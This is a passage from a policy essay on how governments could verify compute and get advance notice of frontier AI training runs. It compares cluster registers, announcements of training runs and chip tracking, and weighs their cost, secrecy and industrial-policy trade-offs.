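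These dates illustrate the mechanism and aren't forecasts. Gan chose how much each country values cooperation and control, and took the six-month lead and 12-month catch-up time from judgments by the AI Futures Project. The model starts when AI can already automate machine learning engineering. In the model, being overtaken during the pause is also decisive, although in Gan's example the leader still reaches the highest capability level before the follower.

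Its growth rate is also high. Doubling every six months means fourfold growth a year, whereas the world's AI compute grew 2.6-fold in the past year. At the slower rate, the simple formula gives 6.9 months after two years instead of 5.1, so the window still shrinks, but more slowly. Countries could prevent most of this shrinkage by limiting new computing capacity during the pause. Monitoring construction would then show whether each side was keeping to the limit, even if it gave no warning of any particular run.

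### Registering clusters, announcing runs or tracking chips

A register of clusters would be the easiest to check, since inspectors can compare it with satellite images and power contracts. If companies had to register when they decided to build, governments would get at least a year's notice of most large campuses. The register would also save officials the months they now spend finding out who is behind a project. But it would need frequent updates because tenants change, and it would not show when registered chips were put to a new use.

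A duty to announce training runs covers both new and existing chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests first requiring advance notice to the government before each frontier run, and later adding a risk assessment or even approval. To check for unannounced runs, auditors could receive anonymised usage reports from the largest data centers. One proposed test sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. If a chip doesn't return a solution in time, it may be busy with unreported work, though the test doesn't show the auditor what that work is.

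Such a duty depends on a clear definition of a run, which is becoming harder to write. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that compute thresholds soon cover smaller companies as the frontier advances. Many thresholds would also have missed early reasoning models, which owe much of their ability to reinforcement learning after pretraining. Developers already update their models almost weekly, and they may eventually train them continuously. Ball would instead regulate the leading companies and all their models. That settles who should report, but officials would still need to know what to ask. A company-wide rule could require notice whenever a developer planned to devote more than a certain share of its chips to one project, at any stage of training.

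In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) would focus on chips and treat buildings as secondary. They point out that only a few companies make the chips, that secret data centers may be hard to find, and that several sites can train one model together. Inspectors would locate chips at the factory or through declarations, then count them at the data centers and install cameras to check that they stay there. Inspectors could also verify the rough location of newer chips by timing their responses to signals from servers in known places.

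Chip tracking would work as well for a converted mine or a fast build as for a conventional campus, because it follows the chips rather than the site. A delivery of 100,000 chips to an old warehouse would stand out immediately. But the delivery would usually come later than a building permit. If chips arrive two months before a site opens, tracking them gives two months of notice, so a government would still want construction reported.

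Tracking also doesn't show what a chip is being used for, so Scher and Thiergart combine it with checks on use. One of these checks would create a lead time where none exists now. Inspectors could limit the connections between groups of chips so that, for example, 128 chips exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with the rest. Developers could still use the chips to answer users' questions, but a large training run across many groups would be very inefficient. To switch to training, a developer would first have to remove the limits, which inspectors on site could see. Scher and Thiergart think this needs only minor changes to existing technology, although they expect most of the other methods they describe to take years of research.

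How small a group of chips governments need to track depends on the threshold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes to ban runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, monitor those above 10<sup>22</sup>, and allow no more than 16 H100e together outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100e could perform about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in 90 days, which is well below the ban but ten times the monitoring threshold. Even under this very strict limit, governments would have to rely on chip owners to be honest about some runs. For runs of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP or more, a government could ignore small groups of chips unless their owners linked a great many of them.

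A domestic regulator would probably benefit most from having companies announce planned training runs, with a chip register as a check. Of the three measures, only announcements reveal plans for existing chips. The register would show which companies have enough chips for the regulator to ask about their plans. Two countries that distrust each other would have more reason to start by tracking chips, since neither could rely on the other's announcements.

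### Cost, secrecy and industrial policy

Reporting costs little compared with a frontier run, and few companies would have to do it. Waiting is more expensive than reporting. A 90-day delay would cost the owner of a 100 MW site about $136 million, according to the Carnegie estimate. But a rule that delays a training run doesn't have to leave the site idle, because the developer can use the chips to serve customers or run experiments in the meantime.

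Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* suggests two tests for measures such as reporting rules. They should cost little even if the feared risks never appear, and they shouldn't create a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse. Reporting easily passes the first test. The second is harder to pass, because officials who know every company's plans could favor one developer over another. A law could reduce that danger by limiting who sees the reports and how they may use them.

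Secrecy is a more serious objection. A developer's competitors would like to know when its next run starts and how many chips it will use, and foreign governments might want a list of the most valuable sites. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) recounts that Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Middle East in March 2026. It also notes that data centers are costly to conceal, so an attacker would learn little from a list of locations that satellite images don't already show. A government would have to protect the users, chip types and dates of runs, which are much harder to find out. It could keep individual reports confidential and publish only totals, as the European Union does with its energy data.

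Secrecy may be harder to overcome between rival states, because inspections good enough to prove compliance can also reveal military or commercial secrets. Gan's model includes the money spent on monitoring but not this security risk, so it may overstate how easy agreements would be to sustain.

Governments also want the data centers they would be regulating. Trump announced support for more of them alongside the September accord, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). Other countries compete for them with subsidies and fast permits. Brookings points out that training is easier to move abroad than answering users' questions, which works better close to the users. A strict rule tied to data centers could therefore push the largest training runs out of the country that adopts the rule.

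A rule that applied to companies wherever they trained would give them less reason to leave. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes going further by making access to advanced chips depend on taking part. Neither measure fully solves the problem, because the host country's law may restrict what a company can hand over to another government.

Reporting also doesn't have to slow construction. If a company reports a new campus on the day it decides to build, officials can assess its plans during construction. Only a developer that already had its chips would have to wait for that assessment.
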